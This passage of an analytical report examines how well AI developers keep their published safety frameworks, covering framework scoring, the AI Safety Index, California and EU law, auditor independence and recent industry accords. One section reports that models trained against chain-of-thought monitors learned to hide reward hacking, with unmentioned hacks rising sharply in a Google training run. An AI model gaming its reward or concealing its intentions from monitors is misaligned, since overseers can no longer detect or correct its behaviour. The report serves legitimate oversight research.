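Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33. Cohere scored lowest, at 8 per cent, and the median was 18. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since they compared it with industries that had decades to develop their methods.

They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that had adopted the best provision any of the 12 had written for each criterion. If company i scores sᵢₖ on criterion k, which has weight wₖ, its total is Σ wₖsᵢₖ and the ceiling is Σ wₖ maxᵢ(sᵢₖ). The ceiling was 54 per cent. The median framework is 82 points short of full marks. A company with that score could gain roughly 36 of those points by copying provisions its rivals have published, but none of the 12 has published text that would earn the other 46.

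Part of the 36-point gap comes from how the ceiling is calculated, so not all of it reflects failed transfer, even though every company can read the others' frameworks. The ceiling takes the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. Suppose each of 12 companies independently had a one-in-three chance of fully meeting each criterion and otherwise scored zero. A typical company would score about 33 per cent, while the ceiling would be about 99 per cent, because at least one company would almost always meet any given criterion. Real companies resemble each other more than this, which makes the effect smaller. Scoring errors also raise the ceiling, because a mistakenly high score can become the highest.

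The gap varies between subjects. For risk governance, which covers matters such as who decides and who audits, the ceiling was 75 per cent and the median 20. For analysing and evaluating risks, the ceiling was 39 per cent and the median 17. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still under development. If so, the gap is largest where knowledge is easiest to get. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, though banks have employed such people for decades. Reluctance to give somebody the power to obstruct a release is a better explanation for that than lack of know-how.

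The more basic limitation is that the study scored text, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. For instance, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, where such results are usually published. It also removed specific capability thresholds that had appeared in its draft framework from the final version, after releasing a model whose results on cyber tests exceeded them.

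Company rankings change when researchers consider evidence beyond written frameworks. Meta's framework scored 21 per cent and Google DeepMind's 20, but AI Lab Watch, which also considered research and other signs of conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta only 5. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to Meta's more explicit written commitments. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the third-placed framework, from the Emirati company G42. The scores are therefore useful for identifying what a company has promised, but a company could reach 54 per cent by copying the best text from each rival, without changing what its staff do.

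### Grading conduct as well as text

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) attempts to grade conduct too. Its summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, including test results, whistleblowing policies and responses to incidents. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the subjects they knew and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute then averaged their grades. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The French developer Mistral came last with an F. It had signed the Seoul commitments, but Stelling and colleagues list it among six signatories that never published a framework.

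One section of the index grades companies' frameworks, and another grades the tests they have carried out. Comparing the two gives a rough check for decoupling. Of the five companies with published frameworks, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored slightly higher for their frameworks than for their testing, OpenAI got the same grade for both, and Google DeepMind scored slightly higher for testing. Each difference is a single step, such as B- against C+, so there is no sign of a company with an excellent framework and no testing. However, the testing grades cover only public testing, which is just part of what a framework promises.

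The index can't get much closer to daily work than that. The institute acknowledges that companies control most of the evidence, that it can't verify what they report, and that its method may undervalue things like safety culture. A company can get a poor grade because its practices are poor or because it discloses little. The grades for frameworks also use SaferAI's indicators, so they don't provide fully independent support for Stelling and colleagues' results. The institute also campaigns for stronger controls on AI, although it left the grading to the panel.

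Its most important finding on commitments is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model nears a danger limit. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A company can close the gap between policy and practice by weakening the policy. Doing so openly has some merit, since a promise that a company would break under pressure misleads everyone who relies on it. But the old promise also gave employees something to cite when they objected to a release, and that is hard to replace.

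### A warning that did not prevent the mistake

Developers can also fail to follow a rule they believe in. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o to read another model's reasoning during programming tasks and look for reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Reading the reasoning worked far better than checking only the model's actions and answers, even though GPT-4o was weaker than the model it monitored.

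Penalising a model in training whenever its reasoning revealed a shortcut helped at first, but with more of this training the model learned to hide its intentions and kept taking shortcuts. Baker and colleagues therefore advised developers not to put strong pressure on written reasoning. Later in 2025, researchers from several companies, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, jointly warned that monitoring models by reading their reasoning was fragile.

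In October 2026 Google reported that it had made this mistake by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning, but the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

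According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of the model's solutions associated with hacking also became 26 per cent more common. If hacking itself rose by that much, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, with silent hacks rising from about 11 to 46 and openly mentioned ones falling only from about 89 to 80. Anyone judging the run by the model's vocabulary would have seen a large improvement even though its behaviour got worse.

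In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is decent evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and not part of any model Google sells, so the percentages may not apply to larger runs.

Anthropic disclosed such an error before Google did. It reported in April 2026 that the code scoring Claude Mythos Preview had been able to see the model's reasoning in about 8 per cent of reinforcement-learning episodes. The scoring could have put pressure on what the model wrote, although seeing the reasoning is not the same as penalising it. Both companies found their errors by checking, so a developer that has reported nothing may have avoided the mistake or may never have checked for it.

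The companies in these cases understood the rule and had good reasons to follow it. Their mistakes don't look like decoupling, because nobody gains legitimacy from an accidental penalty. But a large developer trains models on many kinds of task, each with its own scoring code. If engineers set up 200 kinds of task and handle the reasoning correctly 99 per cent of the time, the chance of getting all 200 right is only about 13 per cent. More warnings won't improve those odds much, but a shared program that removes the reasoning before any scoring code can read it would, provided somebody tests it whenever the training system changes.

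A company may violate its published principles because it never meant to keep them, or because its engineers tried to follow them and failed. An outsider can't easily tell which happened. The threat of a fine may persuade the first kind of company to keep its promise, but it does little for engineers who were already trying, and may make them less willing to disclose an accident that could teach other developers something useful.

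### What the law adds to a framework

California and the European Union now give frameworks some legal force. California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, as quoted by METR. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that substantially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This addresses one complaint from Stelling and colleagues, that outsiders often can't tell a sensible revision from a retreat.

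A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. For example, a framework stating that the company "may consider" delaying a release is very hard to violate. California limits this tactic by listing subjects every framework must cover, including how the developer sets its danger thresholds, but leaves much of the content to the developer. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

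The European Union is more specific about what a framework should contain. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show compliance by following a code of practice. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, and give their framework to the EU's AI Office. The public may see less of the framework than in California, but the AI Office has technical staff and can ask developers questions that the public can't. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, though it must still meet the Act's duties in some other way.

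Incident reports give regulators evidence of what companies do, not only what they have written. California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and serious loss of control, so it probably excludes an accidental penalty in a small training run, like the one Google disclosed voluntarily. Reporting requirements also give companies some incentive not to monitor their models, because those that don't have fewer incidents to report.

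### Auditors, owners and budgets

An outside auditor who can read internal records and interview staff can check whether a company follows its own framework. The audit's reliability depends largely on who chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and had a sample of their readings rechecked by other inspectors. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

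Because the experiment was randomised, it is much stronger evidence than most research on organisations. The audits it tested were also easier than AI audits. An inspector can measure smoke and compare it with a legal limit, whereas an AI auditor has to judge whether a red team tried hard enough. That gives an auditor who wants to keep a client even more room to be lenient.

A company policy needs somebody whose job is to carry it out. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) studied 708 American workplaces that had tried to increase diversity in management. Workplaces that made particular staff or committees responsible saw the broadest gains, while training and evaluating managers achieved the least. Training worked better where somebody was also responsible for the results. Employers that appoint such people may care more about diversity in the first place, but the researchers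 reduced this problem by following the same workplaces over three decades. The study isn't about AI, but safety policies face a similar obstacle when everyone endorses a goal and nobody has to meet it in the near term.

Safety frameworks often leave unclear who can stop a release. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind can do so without the executives' agreement, and it recommended that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to override the company's safety advisers. A company might reasonably want its chief executive to make the most important decisions, but then the safety team needs a way to tell the board it objects.

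A named owner needs resources to carry out a commitment. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team for aligning superhuman AI, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the company had never delivered it and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Both leaders left that month and OpenAI dissolved the team. The promise specified an amount and had two respected owners, but there was apparently no routine for getting the computing power to them. A deployer can fail in the same way on a smaller scale, for example by making a nurse responsible for testing a chatbot without reducing her ward shifts.

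### The White House accord and the Dumfries House Principles

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that covers several of these points. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to review the results. The president called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Internal controls are also of little use if managers can disregard the people who operate them. The same article mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over the hack.

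The original accord had no deadlines, but the White House published some in early December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The last column of the table is an inference from the wording.

| Deadline | Commitment | What a company could leave undone and still comply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Letting the team delay a release |
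| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Giving the auditor full access |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | Building the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Making the standards strict |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance | Holding the meeting |

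These commitments improve on most pledges because they are easy to check. Each company will either have an auditor by New Year's Day or not. But such commitments are also easy to meet just for show, and the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Each company also hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did. Whether the accord changes daily work will depend largely on what the auditors may see, who reads their reports and whether a company can quietly replace an auditor it dislikes.

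The Dumfries House Principles, which developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed in December 2026, are much less specific. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted them. The ten principles include keeping humans in control and building models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Employees and journalists can quote them at a company that seems to have ignored them, but would have trouble proving that it had, because every developer already says its models are safe and honest.

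Existing law might still give voluntary promises some force. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices in the United States, has long treated broken privacy promises as deception and could try to do the same with broken safety promises. It would have a much stronger case if a company broke a specific promise to hire an auditor than if it broke a general promise of honesty. Congress could also make the accord compulsory, and the accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

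A signatory could also write the accord's controls into its California framework, where breaking them could lead to a fine. Accepting that risk would help show that it meant to keep them, since a company that only wanted to look careful would have good reason to leave them out.
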